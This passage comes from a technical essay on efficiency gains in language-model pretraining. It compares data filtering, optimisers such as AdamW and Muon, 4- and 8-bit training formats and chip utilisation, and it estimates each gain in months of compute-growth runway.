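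Dwarkesh Patel, in *pretraining progress is mostly data*, reports on such an experiment. It combined public training recipes and datasets from 2019 to 2025 in runs of up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Over the whole period, better data gave a 12.0-fold gain and better recipes gave a 3.7-fold gain. If the gains were independent, they would multiply to 44-fold, but changing both together gave only about 15-fold, so they overlap.

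Replications of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, matched its score on HellaSwag, a common-sense test, with 3 to 10 times fewer tokens of FineWeb-Edu. Gundlach (2026), in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, objects that early developers used their data badly. OpenAI trained GPT-2 with many passes over a small dataset, whereas the replications used a single pass and a better-chosen amount of data. Gundlach suspects that data quality alone, at a fixed dataset size, accounts for only a 2- to 4-fold gain. Steven Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, guesses an 8-fold gain from better data since GPT-2.

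Repetition probably can't explain Patel's result. By the Chinchilla rule, his largest runs needed about 6 billion tokens, and even the smallest dataset had 9 billion. His choice of tests is a more serious problem. Models trained on the Pile, a broad collection including patents, code and legal opinions, did much worse than those trained on the older dataset of pages linked from Reddit, probably because little of that material helps with easy multiple-choice questions in English. Small models also benefit most from clean text, while some architectural gains, such as those from mixtures of experts, grow with scale. Patel acknowledges that the data improvements might matter less for larger models. The evidence supports Millidge for small models on benchmarks, but the split at the frontier is unknown.

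Recent frontier results don't settle the question either. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examines the losses that OpenAI published for 13 of its models on a fixed sample of its own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year. More compute, better algorithms or more training text similar to OpenAI's code could each have contributed to the faster decline.

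### What better data is worth in months

| Change | Gain | Runway at 5× a year | Runway at 2.5× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Educational filter, on MMLU | 9 | 16 months | 29 months |
| DCLM-Baseline instead of FineWeb-Edu, on MMLU | over 2 | over 5 months | over 9 months |
| Data quality since GPT-2, at fixed dataset size | 2 to 4 | 5 to 10 months | 9 to 18 months |
| Public datasets from 2019 to 2025, on easy benchmarks | 12 | 19 months | 33 months |

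The rows overlap, and most of these gains are already part of the trend. Patel's twelvefold gain took six years, an average of 1.51× a year. Only developers who still train on poorly filtered text, perhaps in a language or field that the public datasets don't cover well, can get the full gain. Most of the datasets in Patel's comparison are selections from the same Common Crawl, and better selection can't keep producing such gains indefinitely.

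## Choosing the optimiser and its settings

Once the model and data are chosen, the 6 × N × D rule determines how much compute the run takes. How far the loss falls for that compute depends partly on the optimiser. After each batch of text, the backward calculation computes a gradient for every parameter, which is the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter increased. The simplest optimiser subtracts a fixed multiple of the gradient from each parameter. This works poorly for language models because gradients differ widely in size between parameters and fluctuate from batch to batch.

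### AdamW and the learning-rate schedule

AdamW, the usual choice for language models over the past decade, deals with both problems. For each parameter w with gradient g, it keeps a running average m of the gradient and a running average v of its square:

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

w ← w − η × m / (√v + ε) − η × λ × w

The constants β₁ and β₂ (for example, 0.9 and 0.98) set how slowly the averages change, and the tiny number ε prevents division by zero. The learning rate η sets the step size, and λ sets the strength of the weight decay in the last term.

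If a gradient stays at 0.001, m and √v both settle at 0.001, so their ratio is 1 and the parameter moves by η at each step. A gradient that stays at 10 produces the same movement. If the gradient alternates between +1 and −1, the parameter moves back and forth by only about a twentieth of η at each step. AdamW therefore takes full steps where the gradients are consistent and very small ones where they are mostly noise.

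The learning rate changes during a run. It starts near zero and rises during a warm-up, because large steps are risky while the optimiser's averages rest on only a few batches. A high rate then gives fast progress, but noise keeps the parameters jumping around their best values. Lowering the rate at the end lets them settle, which reduces the loss further. *Negligible in Size, Significant in Effect* (2026) describes a version of the warmup-stable-decay schedule in which the rate stays at its peak until 80% of the steps are done, then falls in a straight line to zero. With this schedule, a developer doesn't have to fix the length of the run in advance, because the stable phase can be extended.

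### How Muon updates a whole matrix

AdamW treats a weight matrix as a list of unrelated numbers. Muon, introduced in 2024 and first known for a record in the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest in training a small language model quickly, uses the structure of the matrix. Any matrix is a sum of simple patterns, each linking one direction of the input to one direction of the output, with a strength called its singular value. Muon makes these strengths nearly equal before it changes the weights. Liu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training*, adapted it for large models at Moonshot. For a matrix W with p rows, q columns and gradient G, their version has three steps:

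1. **Momentum.** Muon keeps a running sum of gradients, M ← 0.95M + G.
2. **Approximate orthogonalisation.** It divides M by the square root of the sum of its squared entries to get X. It then repeats X ← aX + b(XXᵀ)X + c(XXᵀ)²X five times, with a = 3.4445, b = −4.7750 and c = 2.0315. The result is O.
3. **Scaled step.** It updates the weights with W ← W − η(0.2 × √max(p, q) × O + λW).

The second step keeps the patterns and changes only their strengths, the singular values. Each round turns a singular value s into as + bs³ + cs⁵. After five rounds, starting values of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.01 become 0.68, 0.71 and 0.70, so a ninetyfold difference almost disappears. Liu and colleagues found that ten rounds were more accurate than five but didn't improve the trained model.

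The third step corrects for the shape of the matrix. In a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, the typical entry of O is 1/64. Multiplying by 0.2 × 64 raises it to 0.2, about the size of an AdamW update, so developers can reuse AdamW's learning rate and weight decay. They still use AdamW for parameters outside these matrices and for the layers that encode and predict tokens.

A few strong patterns tend to dominate the updates to a weight matrix. Liu and colleagues suggest that orthogonalisation, which makes the patterns equally strong, stops the model from learning mainly along those few. The weaker patterns may also be useful. This argument is intuitive and unproven, and most of the evidence for Muon is experimental.

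Muon needs less memory than AdamW because it stores one running quantity per parameter instead of two, as PyTorch points out. Muon's extra arithmetic is small when batches are large. For a square matrix with d rows, five rounds of it take about 30d³ FLOP, while training on a batch of B tokens takes 6d²B. The ratio is 5d/B, or 0.5% for 4,096 rows and a batch of 4 million tokens. The share is higher in a mixture of experts because Muon must process every expert's matrices, while each expert receives only some of the tokens.

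Liu and colleagues reported that Muon needed only about 52% of AdamW's training compute to reach the same loss, a gain of almost 2×.

### Speedups against a well-tuned baseline

Many papers on new optimisers claim speedups of 1.4× to 2×. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, a study that first appeared in 2025, argued that poorly tuned AdamW baselines explained much of this. They compared AdamW with ten alternatives. Some of these, such as Lion and Mars, adjust parameters one by one, while others, such as Muon, Soap and Kron, work with whole matrices. The models had 130 million, 300 million, 520 million and 1.2 billion parameters and trained on one to eight times the Chinchilla amount of text. Tuning took three phases:

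1. For each optimiser, the researchers varied one setting at a time and kept any change that lowered the loss by more than 0.003, until nothing helped. They did this for the three smaller models at the Chinchilla amount and for the smallest one at two, four and eight times that amount.
2. They identified the settings whose best values changed with scale and tuned only those in six further combinations of model size and data.
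3. They fitted a formula to the twelve results and used it to predict settings for the 1.2-billion-parameter model.

The study defined speedup as the number of tokens AdamW would need to reach the other optimiser's final loss, divided by the number that optimiser used. No alternative exceeded about 1.4×, which the best matrix-based optimisers reached at 130 million parameters. Their speedup fell to roughly 1.3× at the next two sizes and only 1.1× at 1.2 billion. At the largest size, a minor variant of AdamW did about as well as Muon. Muon reached a lower loss than AdamW at that size but didn't score better on tests, averaging 67.0% across ten of them against AdamW's 67.2%.

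Tuning the baseline made a bigger difference than the choice of optimiser. Many papers had copied the GPT-3 recipe, with a peak learning rate of 0.0006. Wen and colleagues sped up AdamW by up to 2× on a model with about 100 million parameters by tuning only the learning rate. Comparing a well-tuned new optimiser with the untuned recipe could therefore show a twofold speedup even if the new optimiser were no better than AdamW. Giving both optimisers the same settings isn't fair either, since Lion worked best with a weight decay of about 0.6 and AdamW with about 0.1.

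Rankings also changed during training. Some optimisers made fast early progress and then levelled off, and loss curves sometimes crossed more than once while the learning rate was falling. A comparison halfway through a run can therefore misidentify the best optimiser. Rankings also depended on the amount of data. Muon led at the Chinchilla amount, but Soap and Kron overtook it at eight times as much.

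*Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers* (Volkova, Safaryan and colleagues, 2026) showed that fitting a separate scaling law to each optimiser is unstable, because very different constants describe the same runs almost equally well. In its fit for AdamW, one constant was 4,966, with an uncertainty of 4,612. Wen and colleagues used separate fits to predict that Muon would be slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters, so their prediction deserves little weight.

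The measured fall to 1.1× is stronger evidence, but Wen and colleagues used a formula to predict the settings for the 1.2-billion-parameter model and checked them with a full new search only for AdamW. If the formula was less accurate for Muon, poor tuning could explain part of the fall.

### Carrying settings from small models to large ones

A developer can tune a small model many times but a large one hardly at all, so settings found on the small model have to work on the large one. With AdamW, the best learning rate, η, usually differs between the two. Each output of a layer is a sum over its inputs, and AdamW moves every weight in that sum by roughly η, often in directions that add up. In a layer eight times as wide, the same η changes the output about eight times as much.

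Maximal update parametrisation, or muP, adjusts the settings so that each step changes a layer's output by a similar amount at any width. *Towards a Principled Muon under μP* (2026) credits 2021 work by Yang and colleagues with the resulting method for transferring settings between widths. For weight matrices trained with AdamW, the learning rate is inversely proportional to width, so a rate of 0.008 at a width of 512 becomes 0.001 at a width of 4,096. Muon already controls the overall strength of its update, so its learning rate for square matrices can stay the same as width changes, provided Moonshot's extra scaling factor is not used.

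In *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether poor transfer explained the shrinking speedup. They tuned each optimiser on a 190-million-parameter model, then used muP to adjust the settings for models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, also reducing weight decay in proportion to width. Muon, Soap and the related optimiser Shampoo kept a speedup of about 1.4× at every size. The speedup quickly disappeared when they left the settings unscaled. When they scaled Muon's learning rate by a rule that suits AdamW, its speedup at 1.4 billion parameters fell below 1.1×.

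This supports the suspicion that tuning caused some of the decline, though the two studies differ in other ways. Qiu and colleagues trained only on the Chinchilla amount of data and used batches of 0.12 million tokens, compared with at least 0.4 million in the earlier study. They also caution that muP may need further correction when a model's width grows more than tenfold.

A poor setting can waste a large share of a training run's compute. Qiu and colleagues point out that loss may fall only as the 0.05 power of compute, so a 2% change in loss corresponds to roughly a 40% change in compute. If a bad learning rate leaves the loss 2% too high for the model with 10 billion parameters and 200 billion tokens from the earlier examples, a well-tuned run could have reached the same loss with about two thirds of the compute, saving about 115 of the 350 days of chip time. Tuning on a small model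 takes much less compute than this. Training a 190-million-parameter model on the Chinchilla amount of data takes 4.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, so even a hundred trials use less than 4% of the large run's budget.

### Whether the gain survives in larger runs

Wen, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II*, investigated weight decay as a possible cause of the decline. In modern transformers, normalisation layers rescale the signals between layers, so the model's output depends mostly on a weight matrix's direction and hardly changes when the whole matrix is multiplied by a constant. Weight decay therefore acts indirectly, by limiting the matrix's length so that a step of a given size turns it further.

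Their method, Hyperball, controls the turning directly. It fixes the length R of each weight matrix and replaces the update u from Muon or AdamW with a step of fixed relative length:

W ← R × normalise(W − η × R × normalise(u))

Here "normalise" means dividing a matrix by its length. With η = 0.01, a step at right angles to the matrix turns it by about 0.6 degrees, whatever the model's size.

At 1.2 billion parameters, Muon with Hyperball had a speedup of 20–30%, meaning that AdamW would need 1.2 to 1.3 times as many tokens to match it. The advantage grew as training went from one to eight times the Chinchilla amount. Muon with ordinary weight decay had a speedup of only about 10%. Hyperball also made tuning easier. With it, the best learning rate varied by a factor of about 1.4 as the number of layers rose from 4 to 512, compared with 3 for AdamW and 4 for ordinary Muon.

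The researchers also trained models with 8 billion parameters on 159 billion tokens, and Hyperball finished with a loss 0.04 lower than AdamW's. By the Chinchilla loss formula, that would be worth about twice the compute. But they chose the settings for both runs by hand, so a poorly tuned baseline could account for some of the difference. *Tune the Baseline First* (2026) examined another change to Muon's weight decay and found that comparisons without proper tuning overstated the gain about tenfold. The small gain that remained grew with model size, but the largest model had only 94 million parameters.

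In *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, Khona, Vavre and colleagues at Nvidia (2026) report much larger runs, training mixtures of experts with up to 72 billion parameters, 8 billion of them active, on trillions of tokens. They studied large batches, which let a developer spread each step over more chips and finish sooner. Beyond a critical batch size, adding tokens to a batch no longer reduces the number of steps enough to be worthwhile. AdamW's results got worse as batches grew, while Muon and a stabilised version of Soap still trained well with batches of up to 100 million tokens.

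At the standard batch of 25 million tokens, a model with 30 billion parameters scored 73.7% on MMLU with Muon and 73.4% with AdamW. With a batch twice as large, Muon reached 74.8%. The 72-billion-parameter model, trained with Muon at twice AdamW's batch size, averaged 63.5% on coding tests, compared with 59.0% for AdamW, but 80.8% on mathematics, compared with 84.0% for AdamW. The larger-batch runs also started with small batches and gradually increased them, unlike the AdamW baseline. Khona and colleagues transferred learning rates by matching the size of the updates instead of fully tuning each optimiser, and they did not report a compute-equivalent gain.

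These results are consistent with the decline that the first study measured. In Hyperball's experiments, ordinary Muon gave the same gain of about 10% at 1.2 billion parameters, but a different treatment of weight decay can restore much of the lost gain at that size. Nvidia's runs show that Muon remains useful at larger scales, especially with large batches, but not whether its compute advantage shrinks.

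*On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) explains that Muon's gain grows with every doubling of model size if Muon changes the exponent in the scaling law, but stays fixed if it changes only the constant. Forecasts depend on which is true, and the current evidence can't settle it. Volkova and colleagues found that each token used with Muon was worth 2.08 tokens with AdamW in one family of models and 1.41 in another, so architecture and data can affect the result as much as scale does. A gain of 1.1× to 1.4× is a reasonable working range.

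### Fewer steps but longer steps

Most of these comparisons count tokens, which leaves out the extra time that Muon's steps take. *Scaling Muon for Diffusion Transformers* (2026) compared Muon with AdamW on models of 1.3 to 15 billion parameters, of a type used to generate images. Muon had the lower loss at every size after the same number of steps, but AdamW reached the same intermediate losses in less time. When Volkova and colleagues refitted their law with running time in place of tokens, Muon's twofold advantage in data became a 1% advantage in time, although in the same fit Muon also used parameters 22% more efficiently.

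Better software can remove much of this penalty. Nvidia reports a very small loss of training speed with Muon on its GB300 chips, including when training Kimi K2 on 256 of them. Large batches also help, because Muon does its extra work once per step, however many tokens the batch contains. A developer with small batches or unoptimised software should time both optimisers before switching.

### Changing optimisers between training stages

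Most older base models were trained with AdamW, and earlier studies suggested that fine-tuning them with a different optimiser harms them. *The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages* (Zhao, Wertheimer and colleagues, 2026) tested this on models with 1.2 billion parameters. At each training step, the researchers used Muon with a fixed probability and AdamW otherwise. They tried seven probabilities from 0 to 1 in pretraining and the same seven in fine-tuning, and ran each of the 49 combinations three times.

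Using the same optimiser in later training as in pretraining made no consistent difference to final test scores. In continued pretraining, switching optimisers seemed to hurt performance when every combination used the same learning rate, but this effect disappeared once the researchers tuned the rate for each. Models did forget less of their pretraining data when the optimisers matched. On open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and smaller ones, all pretrained with AdamW, fine-tuning with Muon gave a higher average score than fine-tuning with AdamW in five of six cases, mostly by small margins. The two optimisers also performed about equally in reinforcement learning on mathematics. A developer who reuses someone else's model can therefore choose either optimiser if they have the budget to retune the learning rate.

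### What the gains are worth in months

| Gain | Example | Runway at 5× a year | Runway at 2.5× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | Ordinary Muon at 1.2 billion parameters | 0.7 months | 1.2 months |
| 1.3 | Muon with Hyperball at the same size, upper end | 2.0 months | 3.4 months |
| 2 | Moonshot's claim for Muon, or correcting a badly chosen learning rate | 5.2 months | 9.1 months |

The table assumes that Muon's steps take no longer than AdamW's. Much of the gain is already part of the trend, because several leading open-weight developers have switched to Muon. *Gram Newton-Schulz* lists Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-5 among the models trained with it, and *MeqMuon* (2026) adds DeepSeek-V4. For these developers, only further improvements such as Hyperball could add time. Correcting a learning rate gives the twofold gain only if it was badly set, and a careful frontier developer has probably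 tuned it already.

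## Using fewer bits and keeping the chips busy

Once a developer has chosen the model, data and optimiser, how long training takes depends on how many bits the chips use for each number and how much of that time they spend calculating instead of waiting.

### How a chip stores a number

A chip stores a number much as scientists write 6.02 × 10²³. One bit holds the sign, a few bits hold the exponent, which sets the range, and the rest, called the mantissa, hold the digits. Nvidia's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) gives the relative speeds of the shorter formats on its GB200 chip:

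| Format | Exponent bits | Mantissa bits | Largest value | Speed relative to BF16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 (32 bits) | 8 | 23 | 3 × 10³⁸ | below 1 |
| BF16 (16 bits) | 8 | 7 | 3 × 10³⁸ | 1 |
| FP8 (8 bits) | 4 | 3 | 448 | 2 |
| FP4 (4 bits) | 2 | 1 | 6 | 4 |

Halving the bits per number roughly doubles the speed, because circuits for multiplying shorter numbers take up less of the chip and the same memory connection carries twice as many numbers per second. On the newer GB300, 4-bit multiplication is six times as fast as 16-bit (BF16) multiplication.

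In a short format, a value that is too large overflows, and one that is too small becomes zero. Rounding can also erase small updates to the weights. Just above 0.5, neighbouring BF16 values are about 0.004 apart, so a weight of 0.5 that should grow by 0.001 stays at 0.5, however often the optimiser repeats the step. Errors in the same direction build up over a long run until the loss shoots up, which researchers call divergence. Developers therefore use mixed precision, in which the chips multiply matrices in few bits while a master copy of the weights stays in 32 bits.

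### Training in 8 bits

DeepSeek trained V3, a model with 671 billion parameters, on 14.8 trillion tokens. It did most of the matrix multiplications in an 8-bit format (FP8), in both the forward and backward passes, but kept attention, the router and the output layer in 16 or 32 bits.

To avoid overflow, DeepSeek gave each strip of 128 activations (the values passing between layers) its own scaling factor. When it tried coarser scaling for the error signals, a 16-billion-parameter model diverged. The chips also kept only about 14 bits while adding up products, which caused errors of nearly 2% in one test on sums of 4,096 products. DeepSeek therefore moved the partial sums to 32-bit storage after every 128 products.

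In tests on two models, the method's loss differed from that of 16-bit training by less than 0.25%, which is within the random variation between runs. One model had 16 billion parameters and was trained on 1.33 trillion tokens, and the other had 230 billion parameters and was trained on about 0.9 trillion tokens.

### A 4-bit recipe, step by step

With 4 bits, a number can only be 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6, or the negative of one of these. Nvidia's NVFP4 format makes this usable by giving each block of 16 numbers a shared scale, stored in 8 bits and chosen so that the largest number becomes 6. For example, if the largest number in a block is 0.9, the scale is 0.9 ÷ 6 = 0.15.

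| Step | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 0.9 | −0.3 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Divided by 0.15 | 6 | −2 | 0.8 | 0.13 |
| Rounded to a 4-bit value | 6 | −2 | 1 | 0 |
| Multiplied by 0.15 again | 0.9 | −0.3 | 0.15 | 0 |

A single outlier can make the other numbers in its block much less accurate. If the same block also contained a 9, the scale would be 1.5, the 0.9 would come back as 0.75 and the other three numbers as zero. Small blocks limit how many numbers an outlier affects. A rival format, MXFP4, uses blocks of 32 and allows only powers of two as scales, so the scale of 0.15 would become 0.25 and the 0.9 would come back as 1.0. In Nvidia's comparison on an 8-billion-parameter model, MXFP4 needed 36% more tokens to reach the same loss.

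Scaling alone is not enough to keep training stable, so Nvidia's recipe adds four measures:

1. About 15% of the linear layers, mostly at the end of the network, stay in 16 bits. Training diverged when every layer used 4 bits.
2. Weights share a scale across squares of 16 by 16. The backward calculation reads a weight matrix by columns instead of rows, and separate scales for each direction would make it use slightly different weights from the forward pass.
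3. Before calculating the weight gradients, the software multiplies both inputs by a random Hadamard matrix, a rotation that spreads outliers out. A single 8 among fifteen zeros becomes sixteen values of plus or minus 2. The two rotations cancel in the product.
4. The chip rounds gradients at random. A value of 0.8 becomes 1 with a probability of 60% and 0.5 with a probability of 40%, so the average is still 0.8.

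Nvidia tested the recipe by training a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens. The loss stayed within 1% of an 8-bit run's until the learning rate began to fall, and the gap then widened to slightly over 1.5%. Scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, were almost equal (62.58% and 62.62%), but the 4-bit model scored about three points lower on coding. Switching the forward pass to 16 bits for the last 18% of training, which affected about 6% of all the computation, cut the loss gap to 0.5%.

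### Larger 4-bit runs in 2026

*What Matters for NVFP4 Training* (Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues, 2026) combined the best parts of several recipes and reduced the gap further. An 8-billion-parameter model with every layer in 4 bits diverged after 300 billion tokens, which confirmed that some layers must stay in 16 bits. Weaker recipes often looked better at first, and the ranking did not settle until well past 150 billion tokens, so short tests of a 4-bit method can mislead.

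The largest documented 4-bit training run produced Nvidia's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), which has 550 billion parameters, 55 billion of them active, and was trained on 20 trillion tokens. Repeating the whole run in 16 bits for comparison would have been very expensive, so Nvidia copied the model at three points during training and trained each copy in 16 bits for 74 billion tokens. The 4-bit run's loss was on average less than 0.4% higher than that of the copies. The gap may be larger for a model trained in 16 bits from the start.

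The run diverged twice, first at about 8 trillion tokens because a shortcut added up the output layer's gradients in BF16, which lost small contributions. Returning to 32 bits fixed this. Nvidia never found the cause of the second divergence, at about 16 trillion tokens. Switching everything to 16 bits did not stop it, so the 4-bit format was probably not the cause. Lowering the learning rate early did help, and Nvidia shortened the run.

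The table also includes a smaller run from *Full-Stack FP4* (2026), which extends 4-bit arithmetic to the optimiser and attention.

| 4-bit run | Parameters | Tokens | Compared with | Loss gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Full-Stack FP4* | 3 billion | 64 billion | 16 bits | 0.84% |
| Agrusa and colleagues, dense | 8 billion | 1 trillion | 16 bits | under 1.2% |
| Agrusa and colleagues, mixture of experts | 30 billion | 1 trillion | 16 bits | under 0.81% |
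| *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* | 12 billion | 10 trillion | 8 bits | just over 1.5% at the end |
| *Nemotron 3 Ultra* | 550 billion | 20 trillion | 16-bit branches | under 0.4% |

Closing even a small gap in loss takes extra compute. If loss falls as the 0.05 power of compute, closing a 0.4% gap takes about 8% more compute. Nvidia's comparison of the two formats suggests about 13%, since closing a gap of one percentage point there took 36% more tokens. Lower loss does not always mean better answers, though. For *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), Nvidia tried switching to 8 bits late in the run, which improved the loss but not the test scores.

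Researchers still disagree about which techniques keep 4-bit training stable. In *Pretraining large language models with MXFP4 on Native FP4 Hardware*, Cim, Arora and colleagues (2026) traced most of the instability to 4-bit weight gradients, which is consistent with Nvidia's use of rotations there. But in tests on an 8-billion-parameter model, they found that fixed rotations stabilised training, while random rotations and random rounding did not. They used MXFP4, so the best recipe may depend on the format.

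The speed-up can also fall far short of the chip's specification. *Dory1.0-4B* (2026) reports that NVFP4 made training only about 20% faster overall than BF16. If 4-bit multiplications are four times as fast, speeding up only about 22% of the original running time would produce that gain. Attention, the optimiser, communication and converting between formats all take time that shorter numbers may not reduce.

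### How much further the bits can be cut

Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, proposed that training in fewer bits has the same effect as removing parameters. With P bits throughout, a model with N parameters performs like one with

N_eff = N × (1 − e^(−P/γ))³

where γ is a fitted constant, and the cost of training is proportional to N × D × P. The best precision is therefore the one that gives the most effective parameters per bit. Kumar and colleagues found it to be 7 to 8 bits, and warned that below 4 bits a model would have to be more than four times larger to compensate. Setting γ to 4, an illustrative value, roughly reproduces both results:

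| Bits | Effective share of parameters | Gain over 16 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 95% | 1 |
| 8 | 65% | 1.4 |
| 4 | 25% | 1.1 |

On these figures, moving from 8 to 4 bits would lose more than it gained. Later recipes have done much better. The Chinchilla loss formula predicts that cutting the effective share from 95% to 25% would raise the loss of an 8-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens by roughly 5%, but Agrusa and colleagues measured an increase of less than 1.2%. Kumar and colleagues fitted their formula to models of at most 220 million parameters, mostly with whole-number formats and without the protections in Nvidia's recipe.

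Newer scaling laws give a lower optimal precision. *QuEST* (2025) describes stable training with 1-bit weights and activations, but finds that 4 bits is the best trade-off, slightly ahead of 3. *Quartet* (2025) calculates that 4-bit training might have been the best choice for models like Llama 3. In *Rethinking Shrinkage Bias in LLM FP4 Pretraining* (2026), the fitted penalty for using 4 bits shrinks as compute grows but doesn't disappear. However, *Scaling Laws for Floating Point Quantization Training* (2025) finds that at low precision, adding training text eventually makes a model worse, although larger models and smaller scaling blocks postpone this.

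Developers have gone from 32 bits to 16, 8 and now 4. Only two halvings remain before the floor of one bit, and there is little evidence that the benefits of either would outweigh the drawbacks in training. Even the move from 8 bits to 4 is not yet standard. *DeepSeek-V4* describes a training system built for 8 bits that uses 4-bit weights after pretraining, mainly to make the finished model cheaper to run.

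### How busy the chips are

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that goes into the necessary operations:

utilisation = (6 × N × tokens per second) ÷ (number of chips × peak FLOP per second)

Training GPT-3 took 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP, according to *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), and 405 years of V100 chip time, according to *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink* (2022). That is 1.28 × 10¹⁰ seconds, so each chip averaged 2.5 × 10¹³ useful FLOP per second. A V100's peak is 1.25 × 10¹⁴, so utilisation was 20%. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) lists the H100's peak as 9.89 × 10¹⁴, so the chip in the earlier examples, which sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, corresponds to an H100 at 40% utilisation.

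Chips often sit idle while data moves to and from memory. Ordinary attention writes a table of scores for every pair of tokens to the chip's main memory, then reads it back. For a text of 8,192 tokens, each table has 67 million entries, or 134 megabytes in 16 bits. FlashAttention, a widely used program, works through the table in small tiles that fit in the much faster memory next to the calculating circuits. It still compares all the same pairs of tokens, but it keeps running totals so that it never stores the whole table.

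The benefit of faster attention depends on how much of the training time attention takes. In *Scaling Language Models* (2021), DeepMind found that attention took 39% of the time for a 417-million-parameter model but only 8% for Gopher, which has 280 billion parameters. Making attention three times faster would speed up the small model's training by 35% and Gopher's by 6%. The benefit is larger for long texts, which would otherwise need enormous tables of attention scores.

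Chips also wait for each other. With AdamW in mixed precision, a model needs about 16 bytes per parameter for weights, gradients and running averages, so the largest Llama 3 model, with 405 billion parameters, needs about 6.5 terabytes. That is more than 80 H100s can hold, even before they store any activations. Meta combined four ways of dividing the work, described in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024):

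- Tensor parallelism splits individual matrices between chips.
- Pipeline parallelism gives each group of chips some of the layers.
- Context parallelism divides long texts.
- Data parallelism gives each group different examples. In Meta's version, the groups also share out the storage of the model.

Each way of splitting the work among chips adds waiting time. In a simple pipeline with 16 stages and 64 small batches, each chip is idle for 15 of every 79 time slots, or 19%, while the pipeline fills and empties. In V3, transfers between experts would have added about as much time as the calculations took if DeepSeek had not run the two at the same time.

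When memory is short, many developers discard activations during the forward pass and recompute them later, which adds operations. *GLM-130B* (2022) reports a utilisation of 43.3% with the recomputation counted and 32.5% without it. The ratio is 4 to 3, as expected if the chips repeat the whole forward pass and so do eight operations per parameter per token instead of six.

Parallel training and FlashAttention therefore don't reduce the 6 × N × D operations in a run. They mostly let developers train models that would otherwise not fit, or use more chips without wasting most of them.

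### Has system efficiency improved 20-fold or twofold?

In the first version of *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes estimated that such engineering, including shorter number formats, had brought gains of up to 20×. A commenter replied that the true gain was about 2×, because utilisation in large runs had hardly changed. The reply's utilisation figures for PaLM and Llama 3 agree with *MLSYSIM* (2026), a paper on modelling training systems, and with Meta's own report. The reply is the only source for its other three utilisation figures.

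| Year | Run | Chips | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Megatron-LM | 1 V100 | 30% |
| 2022 | PaLM | 6,144 TPU v4 | 46% |
| 2024 | Llama 3 | up to 16,384 H100 | 38–43% |
| 2024 | MegaScale | about 12,000 | 55% |
| 2025 | Llama 4 | about 32,000 H100 | 39% |

GPT-3's 20% utilisation extends the range downwards, but the reported figures still don't rise steadily over time. Larger clusters and faster chips make high utilisation harder to achieve. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports only 21% on Nvidia's B300, or 18% once slow restarts are included. At 21%, a B300 does about 4.7 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second, only 16% more than an H100 in Meta's largest Llama 3 configuration, although the B300's peak is more than twice as high.

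The two estimates use different baselines. In his revised post, Byrnes applies the 20× only to a comparison with an early, careless program on the same machine, and suggests about 3× once engineers have fixed the obvious faults. The commenter compared well-engineered runs over time, as a forecaster should. But utilisation doesn't capture all of the gain from shorter formats. If a run moves from 16 to 8 bits and still reaches 40% of the new, doubled peak, it finishes in half the time with no change in utilisation.

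Adding that gain separately could count it twice if the forecast already includes the higher peak as better hardware. Byrnes describes a similar mistake with utilisation. Suppose a company buys more chips, its utilisation drops from 60% to 40%, and its engineers bring it back to 60%. Their work is valuable, but a forecast that already assumes 60% utilisation for the new chips should not add a further gain of 1.5×.

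Gundlach supports the lower estimate with data from the NanoGPT speedrun, where savings other than reduced FLOP made training only about 1.1 times faster from 2024 to 2026. For 2019 to 2024, he estimates a factor of about 2.25 from the cost of reproducing GPT-2, but his inputs could be wrong by a factor of four. The best-supported figure for gains beyond reduced FLOP and better chips is about 2× since 2019.

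### The remaining room in months

The estimate for moving from 8 to 4 bits assumes that 85% of the work becomes two to three times faster, as on Nvidia's GB200 and GB300, and subtracts 8 to 13% for the higher loss. It covers only matrix multiplication, so it is an upper estimate.

| Change | Gain | Runway at 5× a year | Runway at 2.5× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 to 4 bits, as measured for Dory | 1.2 | 1.4 months | 2.4 months |
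| 8 to 4 bits, upper estimate | 1.5 to 2.1 | 3 to 6 months | 5 to 10 months |
| Utilisation from 40% to 55% | 1.4 | 2.4 months | 4.2 months |
| Utilisation from 40% to 100%, out of reach | 2.5 | 7 months | 12 months |
| 4 bits to 1 with no loss of quality, hypothetical | 4 | 10 months | 18 months |

Nvidia already trains its own large models in 4 bits, so the trend is starting to include that gain. A developer still using 16 bits, or running its chips at 20% utilisation, has more to gain than the leaders. For the leaders, better utilisation will mostly offset the extra time chips spend waiting in larger clusters.

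## Buying better chips, and how long chips can keep improving

A developer whose chips are already busy can still get more FLOP per dollar by buying newer ones. The gain is the improvement in price-performance, which is a chip's operations per second divided by its price.

### Where the gains come from

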